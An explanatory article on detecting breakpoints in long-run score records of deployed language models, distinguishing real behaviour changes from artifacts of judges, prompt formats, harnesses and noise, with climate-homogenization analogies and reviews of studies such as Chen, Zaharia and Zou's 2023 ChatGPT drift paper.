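# Detecting breakpoints and artifacts in long-run records of deployed model behaviour

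## Why a jump in a model's scores has more than one possible cause

Companies, researchers and regulators that depend on an AI language model often keep testing it after its release. They send it the same questions every day or every month, score the answers and plot the average. The resulting series of scores for one model service on one measure is called a record. Most long records have breakpoints, which are dates when the level, trend or spread of the scores changes. Some breakpoints come from a behavioural shift, meaning the model people are using has started to act differently. Others are artifacts, meaning something in the measurement changed while the model stayed the same.

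A drop in scores looks the same on a chart whether the product got worse or the scoring changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes two mistakes a team can make when its scores fall. It may roll back a healthy product, or it may ship a real regression because somebody dismissed the alarm as a quirk of the scoring. Climatologists face a similar problem whenever a long temperature series jumps, and people who track AI models can try to borrow their methods.

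### From one question to one point on the chart

Suppose a tester sends a model 500 questions a week, one of which asks it to explain to a patient why antibiotics do not cure a cold. Each question is sent in a prompt format, which is the wording, layout and answer instructions around it, such as a request to stay under 150 words. The harness is the software that sends prompts, sets sampling options and extracts answers. The format or the harness can change without anyone meaning to change the test. For example, a colleague might tidy a template, or a software update might lower the default limit on answer length so that long explanations stop mid-sentence.

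A request to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs reach the model, carries a model name. That name may be a snapshot, a dated identifier that the provider presents as unchanging, or an alias, which the provider may point to a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the model behind its alias chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind the single name deepseek-chat. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a firmer promise that the model behind an ID stays constant for as long as the ID exists, though this does not cover aliases. Anthropic's newer IDs carry no date but still work as snapshots.

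The system behind a model's name includes more than its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself. The provider puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. Safety classifiers screen the traffic, and routing software picks the machine, and sometimes the model, that handles each request. Abraham and Bucknall add retrieval, tool access, the amount of computation allowed for each answer, and quantization, which rounds the weights to a lower numerical precision. The hosting company Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which hosts the same weights, does not.

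*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently under the same identifier, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. A snapshot guards against replacement but does little about changes in delivery. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed offered outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering an API call matched the one in the published safety evaluation.

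A model would probably answer the same question slightly differently on a second try, because it chooses words partly at random. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of ChatGPT from March and June 2023, also asked the same version twice. Its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats these rates as the closest published counterpart to a test in which nothing has changed.

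Next the harness has to find the answer in the reply. If the task is to write an explanation for a patient, it can take the whole text. For a multiple-choice question it looks for a letter, and if an updated model starts to write "The answer is (B)" where the harness expects a bare B, the harness marks right answers wrong. The resulting drop in the score looks like a loss of knowledge, but it comes from a change in the model's style.

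Scoring answers to open-ended questions requires a judge, the model or person that assigns the scores, and a rubric, the written criteria and scale that the judge applies. The judge is now often a language model behind its own API, so the changes described above can affect it too. Li had several versions of a judge score the same set of about 1,500 answers from a public dataset. Replacing Google's gemini-3.1-pro with gemini-3.5-flash raised the average for helpfulness by 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the original judge but telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work, and to pick the lower mark when undecided between two, cut the average by 0.152.

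The final averaging step can also change the score. If the service times out on 50 of the 500 questions and 324 of the other 450 answers pass, the score is 72% when the harness excludes the time-outs and 65% when it counts them as failures.

### The same problem with thermometers

A weather station's readings depend on fewer steps than a model's scores, but they can also jump when the thing being measured hasn't changed. ETCCDI's *Climate Data Homogenization*, a guide from an international expert team on climate indices, gives the example of a station that moves from a hilltop to a valley floor 300 metres lower. Its temperature series will probably show an abrupt warming on the date of the move. At the textbook rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the jump would be about 2 °C, which is more than all the global warming so far, and none of it would reflect a change in the region's climate.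 A replacement thermometer that reads half a degree high would cause a smaller false jump. Artifacts can also develop gradually. In the guide's other example, a tree planted beside a garden station shades the instruments a little more each year as it grows, which gives the series a false trend without a jump.

Homogenization means finding such artifacts in a record and adjusting the data to remove them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes the aim as adjusting climate records, "if necessary", so that the remaining variation comes only from the climate. Climatologists usually start by checking the station's history for who moved what, and when. They then build a reference series, usually a weighted average of neighbouring stations, and look for breaks in the difference between the station and that reference. Neighbouring stations share the region's weather, so a jump at only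 one of them points to a change at that station rather than in the weather.

Possible breaks are much more frequent in AI records than in temperature records. The WMO's homogenization guidelines give roughly 20 years as the typical gap between detected breaks in European temperature series. The releases behind deepseek-chat came about every two months, and the tester's own changes of judge, rubric and template can add more breaks. A monthly record of that service would have about two points between releases, too few to establish a level, so a tester has to measure far more often than the chart seems to require.

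The climate of a valley does not warm by 2 °C overnight and stay there, so a climatologist who sees such a step in the record has good reason to suspect the weather station first. A provider, however, can replace a model in an afternoon, so a real shift in behaviour also tends to appear as a sudden, lasting step. The shape of the step therefore gives the tester no comparable reason to suspect the instrument.

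### A sum with too many unknowns

For an average score, the simplest description of the whole chain is a sum:

**recorded score = model behaviour + judge offset + prompt-format offset + noise**

In symbols, the recorded score on date t is R(t) = M(t) + J(t) + F(t) + e(t). M is the average score that the served model would earn with the judge, rubric, prompt format and harness used on a chosen starting date. J is the number of points that the current judge and rubric add or subtract compared with the original ones. F is the equivalent for the prompt format and the harness, including its extraction and averaging rules. By convention, J and F are both zero on the starting date. The equation needs such a convention because adding five points to M on every date and subtracting five from J would not change the recorded scores. It therefore describes changes since the starting date and does not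 give a true score.

Now let the record stand at 72 one month and 60 the next. Noise is the easy term. If the judge simply passes or fails each of 500 answers, an average in this range has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 3. A fall of 12 is four times that. (The calculation treats each month's questions as a fresh random draw. Asking the same 500 again should make the noise smaller still.) Something changed, then. But all that the record supplies is the total, and quite different histories add up to it:

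| What happened between the two dates | Model | Judge | Prompt format | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's update made answers worse | −12 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| A stricter judge took over | 0 | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| A new template cut answers short | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| The model improved, the judge grew stricter and the template got worse | +3 | −10 | −5 | −12 |

In the last of these the model got better while its score fell by a sixth.

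Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several sets of values fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot show which set is correct. Asking 50,000 questions instead of 500 would remove almost all the noise but still leave one equation with three unknowns. A tester can get around this with a second measurement in which some of the terms cannot have changed. For example, a tester who kept the first month's answers can give them to the second month's judge. If they still average 72, the judge's scoring has not shifted, at least for answers like those. Climatologists use the same idea when they subtract one station's record from a neighbouring station's to get a difference series.

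The sum is a simplification because it treats a change of judge as a constant offset that moves every answer's score by the same amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested that assumption by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 came closest to a constant offset, with scores rising by about a third of a standard deviation. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 did not resemble an offset, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

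Zhang and Yang found that all 252 judge outputs they checked could be read normally and that the written justifications still differed from proposal to proposal, which counts against a software fault. Only the scores had stopped varying. A record that relied on this judge would stay almost flat however much the model under test improved or declined, and no correction to J could recover the lost information. A judge can fail in three ways (a shifted scale, a changed ranking, or a lost ability to discriminate), and the average alone is not enough to tell them apart.

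The terms also interact. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt for the new Mistral judge without changing its meaning, the spread of the judge's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, but the same rewording did not change the old version's scores. The effect of a prompt format thus depends on the model, and a single F for all dates may be wrong after an update. Li's stricter instructions lowered the average score for helpfulness but raised the average for verbosity by 0.025, so a tester also cannot apply the offset for one measure to another. The additive model is still useful as a first account of what could have changed, but anyone who uses it to correct a record has to show that the offset was close to constant for the answers in question.

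### What counts as the model changing

The term M covers the service as users experience it, so a change to the provider's system prompt or a fault in the serving software counts as a behavioural shift even when the weights are unchanged.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows why the narrower definition, which counts only changes to a model's weights, would be unhelpful. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. It had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, a caching bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A new line in the system prompt also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and on one evaluation that line accounted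 for a 3% drop in two models' scores. None of these changes altered the weights, but they left programmers with a worse assistant for several weeks.

The direct API was unaffected throughout, so someone tracking the same models there would have been right to report no break. A record therefore has to specify the service as well as the model.

Serving faults can also affect only some requests. In the summer of 2025 a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, as InfoQ (2025) reported, while two other bugs corrupted outputs on some of the company's hardware. A tester whose requests were routed correctly would have seen no effect from the routing error. A record can therefore miss or exaggerate a real change in behaviour, depending on when and from where the harness sends its questions.

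Borderline cases are classified by who controls the setting. If the provider lowers the default reasoning effort and the harness leaves that option alone, the tester sees what other users of the default see, and the fall in scores belongs to M. If the tester lowers the effort in the harness, the model on offer has not changed, and the fall is an artifact. Likewise, the provider's standing instructions are part of the service, while any the tester adds are part of the prompt format.

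### Detection and attribution

A single record can often show when something changed (detection), given enough measurements and a fair estimate of the noise. Working out what changed (attribution) requires evidence from outside the record, such as a note of a software update or a set of old answers to score again.

A monitoring system can detect a change in scores and still get its cause wrong. Li simulated a system that tracked a product's scores and, separately, a set of fixed answers with trusted human scores, which the current judge re-scored at intervals. In 60 runs, the judge became harsher while the product stayed the same. With 50 fixed answers and one re-scored for every twenty new items, the system raised an alarm in all 60 runs but attributed the change to the product in 48 of them. With 200 fixed answers and one re-scored for every five new items, it attributed the change to the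 judge every time. A team that acted on the wrong attribution would have tried to fix a product that worked.

Anthropic has had trouble determining both whether its models' behaviour had changed and why. In early March 2026 its staff found complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. In the 2025 episode the complaints reflected real bugs, but each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ quoted the company as describing a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The corrupted outputs began on 25 August, and *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident notice, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes. An outside tester who saw scores fall in the last week of August would have known the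 date of the drop more than two weeks before learning its cause.

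## What studies of API models over time found

Outside testers were already looking for changes like these in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and reported large changes in both. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Papers published in 2026 still cite the result, although its most quoted numbers depend heavily on how the team chose and scored its questions.

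### Two versions, one harness

OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API as snapshots, so the team could send the same questions to the March and June versions and score the answers by the same rules. They used no system prompt of their own and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.1. The revised paper covers eight tasks, including arithmetic, medical exam questions and writing code.

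The study thus compared two dated models and did not follow one model name over time. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the drop in GPT-4's coding score as happening "without any version change", but the two scores came from different versions.

Using one harness and one set of scoring rules is a strength of the design, because it keeps the judge and prompt-format terms in R = M + J + F + e at zero, so any difference beyond noise must originate in the model. But a fixed harness can still exaggerate a change or reverse its direction, because its effect depends on how the model writes its answers. Both of the paper's best-known results have this problem.

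### Prime numbers

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Each prompt had the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so always answering yes would have scored 100% and always answering no would have scored zero. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the updates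 had only changed which answer each model usually gave.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and in the revised paper GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two pairs of figures fit together. If a share p of the test numbers are prime, and the model gets a fraction a of the primes and a fraction b of the composites right, then

**accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b**

In the first version all the numbers were prime (p = 1), so the score was a. In the revision half are prime (p = 0.5). The revised paper reports that 49.9% of GPT-4's June answers correctly called a composite number composite, and 48.8% wrongly called a prime composite. (The paper prints the sum as 99.7%, but it is 98.7%.) Subtracting 48.8 from the 50% of questions that were primes leaves 1.2% that GPT-4 got right. That is 2.4% of the primes, the same as in the first version. Adding 49.9 and 1.2 gives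 the new headline score of 51.1%.

The March score can be split the same way if the 97.6% on primes carried over. GPT-4 must then have got 70.4% of the composites right. With a and b known for both months, the formula gives the score for any mix of numbers:

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Half primes, half composites (revision) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
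| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% primes) | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |

If less than about 24% of the test numbers are prime, GPT-4's measured accuracy rises between March and June instead of falling. No mix of primes and composites is the correct one, so no single figure describes how GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes changed over that period.

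The choice of composites also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version of GPT-4 got almost no composites right, but the revised figures imply that it got 70% right. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score 83.7% on the revised test, close to the 84.0% that GPT-4 scored in March.

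This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was relying only on last digits. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers closely and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. But they also found that it wrongly claimed 4,323 is not divisible by 3, and Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it would list a number's possible divisors and then say none worked, without trying any. The revised test has a balance of yes and no answers, but it still can't distinguish a model that tests for primality from one that uses the last-digit shortcut.

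### The step-by-step reasoning that disappeared

One change in the prime-number task was real regardless of how the answers were scored. GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June because the model had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this.

A second arithmetic task shows more clearly how much accuracy GPT-4 lost when it stopped reasoning step by step. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked 500 times how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version. When they dropped the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, a gap small enough to be noise. So the two versions were about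 equally good at answering straight away, and almost all of the fall came from the June version no longer working through the problem when asked.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of change as a change in behaviour, not capability. They say a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning afterwards can bring out or suppress them. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

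The distinction matters more for explaining a change than for recording one. A company whose software relied on the March version's reasoning got worse answers in June, even if the model could have done better with another prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effect on users can be much the same either way. For someone keeping a record, the happy-number result is a behavioural shift, and the only mistake would be to label it a loss of mathematical ability. James Zou, one of the study's authors, was cautious about such labels. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

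### Code with extra marks around it

For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic checker. The prompt asked for the code only. They submitted each reply to the checker unedited and counted it as "directly executable" if it was valid Python and passed the site's tests. The share of directly executable replies fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

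The June versions had started to put three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three backticks after it. Chat programs use these marks to display code in a box, but they cause an error in a Python interpreter, so a correct program inside them scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct.

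In the revision the team stripped away everything that wasn't code and submitted the answers again:

| | March, as written | June, as written | March, code only | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

After cleaning, GPT-4's fall of 42 points became a rise of 18. With 50 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points for the fall and 10 for the rise, so the fall is far larger than sampling noise would explain. The rise is just under two standard errors, which is weaker evidence that GPT-4 got better at coding. GPT-3.5's change after cleaning was only one problem.

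Chen and colleagues kept the original figures as their main result. They argue that ignoring an instruction to return only code is still a harmful change. This is true for a program that runs the model's output directly, but someone copying code out of a chat window wouldn't have noticed the change. The team could separate the formatting from the code afterwards only because it had saved the raw answers, not just passes and fails.

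### Which changes were real

Every answer in this study went through the same harness, so no change could be purely an artifact. However, the scoring could still determine how large a real change looked, or in which direction. The table below marks a change as "both" if the model behaved differently but another reasonable scoring rule or choice of questions would have made the change disappear, shrink greatly or reverse. The figures are percentages for March and June.

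| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 | Both: the usual answer changed, and the mix of numbers set the size |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 | Behavioural shift |
| Answering sensitive questions | 21 → 5 | 2 → 8 | Behavioural shift, though weak evidence for GPT-3.5 |
| Answering the same questions under a jailbreak prompt | 78 → 31 | 100 → 96 | Behavioural shift for GPT-4, little change for GPT-3.5 |
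| Answering opinion surveys | 97.6 → 22.1 | up 2 points | Behavioural shift |
| Code accepted as written | 52 → 10 | 22 → 2 | Both: new formatting, which the checker rejected |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 1.2 → 37.8 | down almost 9 points | Both for GPT-4, unclear for GPT-3.5 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 → 82.4 | down 0.8 points | Small behavioural shift for GPT-4 |
| Visual puzzles | up 2 points | up 2 points | Too small to separate from noise |

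The change on sensitive questions is among the easiest to interpret because people labelled every reply by hand. In June, GPT-4 answered fewer of the 100 questions and more often resisted the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. In the opinion survey, it declined to answer most questions on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions.

Formatting also distorted the results of the search task, but in the opposite direction from the code task. Chen and colleagues ran the search task through LangChain, a software framework that required replies in a set format. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the correct answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the software returned an error. Some of the later 37-point gain therefore reflects better formatting. GPT-3.5's improvement on primes has a similar explanation. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason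 its way to the right answer, so it was marked wrong even when its conclusion was right.

A stable average can also hide many changed answers. GPT-3.5's score on the medical exam fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, with new mistakes and corrections nearly cancelling each other out. To judge how much of such change was random, the team compared repeat runs of a single version on the opinion survey. These differed by at most 7%, while 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues report this check for only one model on one task.

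The revision also proposed a common cause for the changes, namely that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test, the team asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version put its answers in brackets but capitalised the first letter, so exact matching marked nearly all of them wrong. The results of other instruction tests are harder to explain as scoring artifacts. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

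### Eighteen months of materials predictions

A longer record comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) had GPT models predict the band gap of chemical compounds, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current through the material. They repeated the test at several dates over 18 months, up to December 2025, with the same prompts and compounds. They asked about each compound ten times and took the most common number as the model's prediction. The score is the root mean square error in electronvolts (eV), a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses, so lower is better.

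| Model | Average error over the period | Largest departure from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT-FT (fine-tuned on the task) | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

The paper calls the fine-tuned model GPT-FT and does not name the GPT model it was based on. GPT-FT's error changed by 13% even though the team had trained it for this task, so fine-tuning did not keep the record steady.

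Venugopal and colleagues trace GPT-4o's 43% to a change on 20 November 2024 at OpenAI's endpoint, the address the harness sends its requests to. OpenAI released a new dated snapshot of GPT-4o that day. Because the test's prompts and compounds stayed fixed, a jump that coincides with a known release is good evidence of a behavioural shift. Climatologists reason the same way when a break in a temperature series falls on the date of a documented station move. The timing also suggests that the harness was calling an alias, since a fixed snapshot should not have changed when a new one appeared.

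The size of the jump is less certain than its date. A 43% departure from an average of 1.9 eV is about 0.8 eV, but the paper describes the one-day change as nearly half a unit. Either something else contributed to the largest departure or one of the figures is imprecise.

The smaller percentages are even harder to interpret. The largest departure from an average tends to grow as a tester adds dates, even if only the noise varies, so the 9% for GPT-4 could reflect a small update or none. The ten answers per compound could have provided an estimate of the noise for comparison, but the paper's summary of the record gives only the average and the largest departure.

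### Fifteen days of GardenBench

Daily testing should make it easier to see when a model changes. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this purpose that costs less than $50 to run in full. It has 11 groups of questions, called suites, on tasks such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word or reading a transit map. The paper reports results for 16 models between 17 and 31 August 2026. Most were tested once a day, and the more expensive ones less often. Each model gets one attempt at each question and must match the expected answer exactly. Its score for the day is the average of its suite scores.

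The scores varied enough from day to day to change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found no steady trend for any model but suggest that models "may both progress and degrade" after release. Chance could produce the same pattern, and the team did not run the test twice on one day to measure how much an unchanged model's scores vary.

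The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the noise in daily scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same fixed chance of passing every question within a suite, its daily score would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two days would have one of about 4.5. The real noise is probably smaller, because some questions are so easy or so hard for a model that the result never varies. Three suites are missing from the published breakdown, so the estimate fills them in from the model's overall average. The paper also gives the number of questions as 105 in one place and 102 in another, while its table of suites adds up to 107.

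GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If the true gap is one point, noise of this size would put GPT-5.5 ahead on about four days in ten, and half as much noise would still put it ahead on one day in three. Noise could therefore explain the changes in ranking between these two models, even if neither model changed.

Noise also helps explain which models moved most. The two DeepSeek models had the largest swings, but they can't process images, so they took only the four text suites, with 35 questions in total. One of those suites has only five questions, so one different answer there moves their score for the day by 5 points, compared with less than 2 for a model that takes all 11 suites. The standard error for DeepSeek V4 Flash is about 6.5 points, twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the five questions are also poorly suited to a long record. One asks for today's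 date, which changes daily and which a model without outside tools can't look up.

Sampling noise could thus account for most of the movement that the paper describes, though the exact share can't be known without repeated runs. Some of the rest may depend on the day of the week. GardenBench starts at 2 a.m. every day, which controls only for the hour, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found that one model's performance on a physics task varied with both the hour and the day of the week.

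In an earlier trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and fell slightly the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change and the drop may be connected. They may be, but a score that has just reached its highest point will usually fall the next day anyway. On 27 July Command A+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, also dropped below two models that it had beaten the day before, which an update at OpenAI can't explain.

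GardenBench also has the same scoring problem as the 2023 code task. Anthropic's models often added reasoning to their answers when told not to, and the harness marked those answers wrong even if they contained the right solution. Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on decoding words, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5, and extra text may account for part of that gap. If an update made one of these models terser, its score could rise suddenly even if it was no better at decoding.

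### Two dates and no fixed reference

A comparison of two dates cannot show whether a change was sudden or gradual, when it happened, or how much scores usually vary between dates. The 2023 study partly avoided this problem by comparing snapshots, so the team knew in advance where the versions differed. Studies that retest the same model name lack this information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one such study, which tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also reports that none of the studies of deployed models it reviewed stated the smallest change it could detect.

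Even a large difference between dates needs further evidence before it can be attributed to a change in the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured how strongly its judgements influenced an AI agent's preferences. The measured influence averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Statistical tests confirmed that the results differed, and the paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. But a broken parser that returned a default value could also produce eight exact zeros. The team checked that the protocol and model name were the same, which does not rule out a fault elsewhere in the software. Running a frozen model through the same harness in both months would have been a better test, because a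 zero from that model too would have suggested a fault in the harness.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows how much measuring a model twice through the same route can change the conclusion. Its data on Claude Sonnet 4.6 came partly through a command-line program, which adds its own text to every prompt, and partly through the API directly. A measure of how far the model favours whichever option comes first differed by −0.057 between the two routes. The added text may not explain this difference, because the measure also moved by −0.091 between two dates on the same route. That left +0.034 for the added text and everything else, too little to distinguish from zero. As a scale for judging such differences, the paper also reports that 97.5% to 98.8% of answers agreed when identical prompts were sent to Claude models two to four weeks apart.

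Few of these projects ran a frozen model next to the service they were tracking. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested an open model on local hardware alongside GPT-4o mini, but to compare how much their answers varied when repeated, not to check a long record for artifacts. Venugopal and colleagues had already tested Llama and Mistral models on the same band-gap task, and they recommend frozen open models for work that has to stay stable over time, but their 18-month record contains only GPT models. If it had included one of the open models, a steady score from that model on 20 November 2024 would have shown that the harness had not changed that day.

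## Setting up the record and logging every change

A tester has to decide what to hold constant, save and write down before taking the first measurement, because some gaps can't be filled later. For example, a tester who didn't run an open model alongside GPT-4o in November 2024 can't add that run now, and nobody can rescore an answer that the harness discarded. Many of the doubts about the studies above come from gaps of this kind.

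Weather services face the same problem whenever they replace an instrument. WMO's *Managing changes*, a guidance page for people who run climate observations, tells them to keep the record comparable throughout a change, because a break can hide the real trend. To do this, good stations keep metadata, which are dated notes on the station's location, its instruments and when those instruments were moved or replaced. They also run the old and new instruments in parallel before switching. Both practices carry over to AI models, but parallel running works on a very different timescale.

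### What to fix before the first measurement

The tester first chooses which model name to send, using a snapshot to record one particular model or an alias to record what customers get from that alias. A tester who follows an alias can also track the snapshot it points to at the start. If the provider later moves the alias, the two records will usually start to differ on that date.

The harness should save the model name the API returns as well as the one it requested. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends storing a model identifier and a time with every run, but its example identifier, gpt-4-turbo, has no date, so it doesn't show which version answered. The paper's trial had a similar problem because the team used Anthropic's chat website, which shows no fixed version number. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The team suspected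 a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but it had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the result just as well.

For every call, the tester should keep the exact text sent, the sampling options, the time, the full reply, any error message and the reason the reply ended, which shows whether the model finished or hit a length limit. The tester should also keep the judge's full output. Storage costs almost nothing, since 500 answers of 150 words come to about half a megabyte, or 26 megabytes for a year of weekly tests.

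These files should be on the tester's own machines. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals tool, including the graders customers had set up in it, to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with the reusable prompts customers kept on its servers. It gave almost six months' notice, but a tester who missed the notice could have lost both the questions and the scoring rules.

The test set should then stay the same. Questions whose right answers change, such as what today's date is, don't belong in it. A tester who later wants harder questions should start a second record and leave the first unchanged. Sorting the questions by type and scoring each type separately also helps. In the *Test Before You Deploy* trial, tasks with structured output changed a lot between Claude versions while the database and login functions stayed stable, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

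The setup also needs two references. The first is a frozen model that answers the same questions through the same harness, so the tester can compare the live service with it. An open model on the tester's own hardware is the safest choice, as long as both the weights and the serving software stay fixed. Rented copies vary in how stable they are. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old deployments available. Groq, however, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

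The other reference is an anchor set with trusted scores, which the tester sets aside at the start to check the judge. These scores have to come from people or from a judge whose results the tester already accepts. They are much harder to get after a suspicious jump, because by then nobody knows which judge to trust.

### What goes into the change log

A change log needs the date and time of each change, the component, the old and new versions, and how the tester found out about the change. The following example is for a record in which a Claude model judges GPT-4.1's answers. The two retirement notices are real, and the other entries are invented.

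| Date (2026) | Component | Change | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Judge | Anthropic will retire claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on 30 November | Provider's notice |
| 14 October | Model | OpenAI will shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027 | Provider's notice |
| 19 October | Judge | claude-sonnet-5-5 starts scoring the same answers as the old judge | Own decision |
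| 4 November | Harness | Limit on answer length goes from 500 to 800 tokens | Own decision |
| 12 November, 02:00–03:00 | Model | Output probabilities shift, no notice found | Own test, cause unknown |
| 23 November | Judge | claude-sonnet-5-5 takes over | Own decision |

Changes like the one logged on 4 November are easy to forget to record, because people often don't think of a length limit as part of the test. But changing it can shift the average as much as a new model can. As a simple safeguard, the harness can hash its settings, templates and rubric at the start of each run, and exit if the hash has changed without a new log entry.

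Providers sometimes force such changes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, a common setting in test harnesses, among the options that the company removed in the API version of 21 October 2026. Requests that include it now fail. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any value other than the default. A harness that always set temperature to 0 has to drop the setting when it moves to one of these models. The answers will then vary more from run to run, even if their average quality stays the same.

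The log also helps the tester avoid making two changes at once. In the example, the judge and the model both have to be replaced within seven weeks. If the tester replaced them on the same day, the record would show only their combined effect.

### How long to run old and new versions side by side

According to WMO, running the old and new systems in parallel lets people work out transfer functions, the rules for converting one instrument's readings into the other's. WMO recommends at least one year of overlap, and preferably two, because the difference between the instruments can vary with the season. A thermometer in a new shelter may read too warm in strong summer sun but match the old one in winter fog, so two weeks of overlap in January would give the wrong rule for July. A second year shows whether the pattern repeats.

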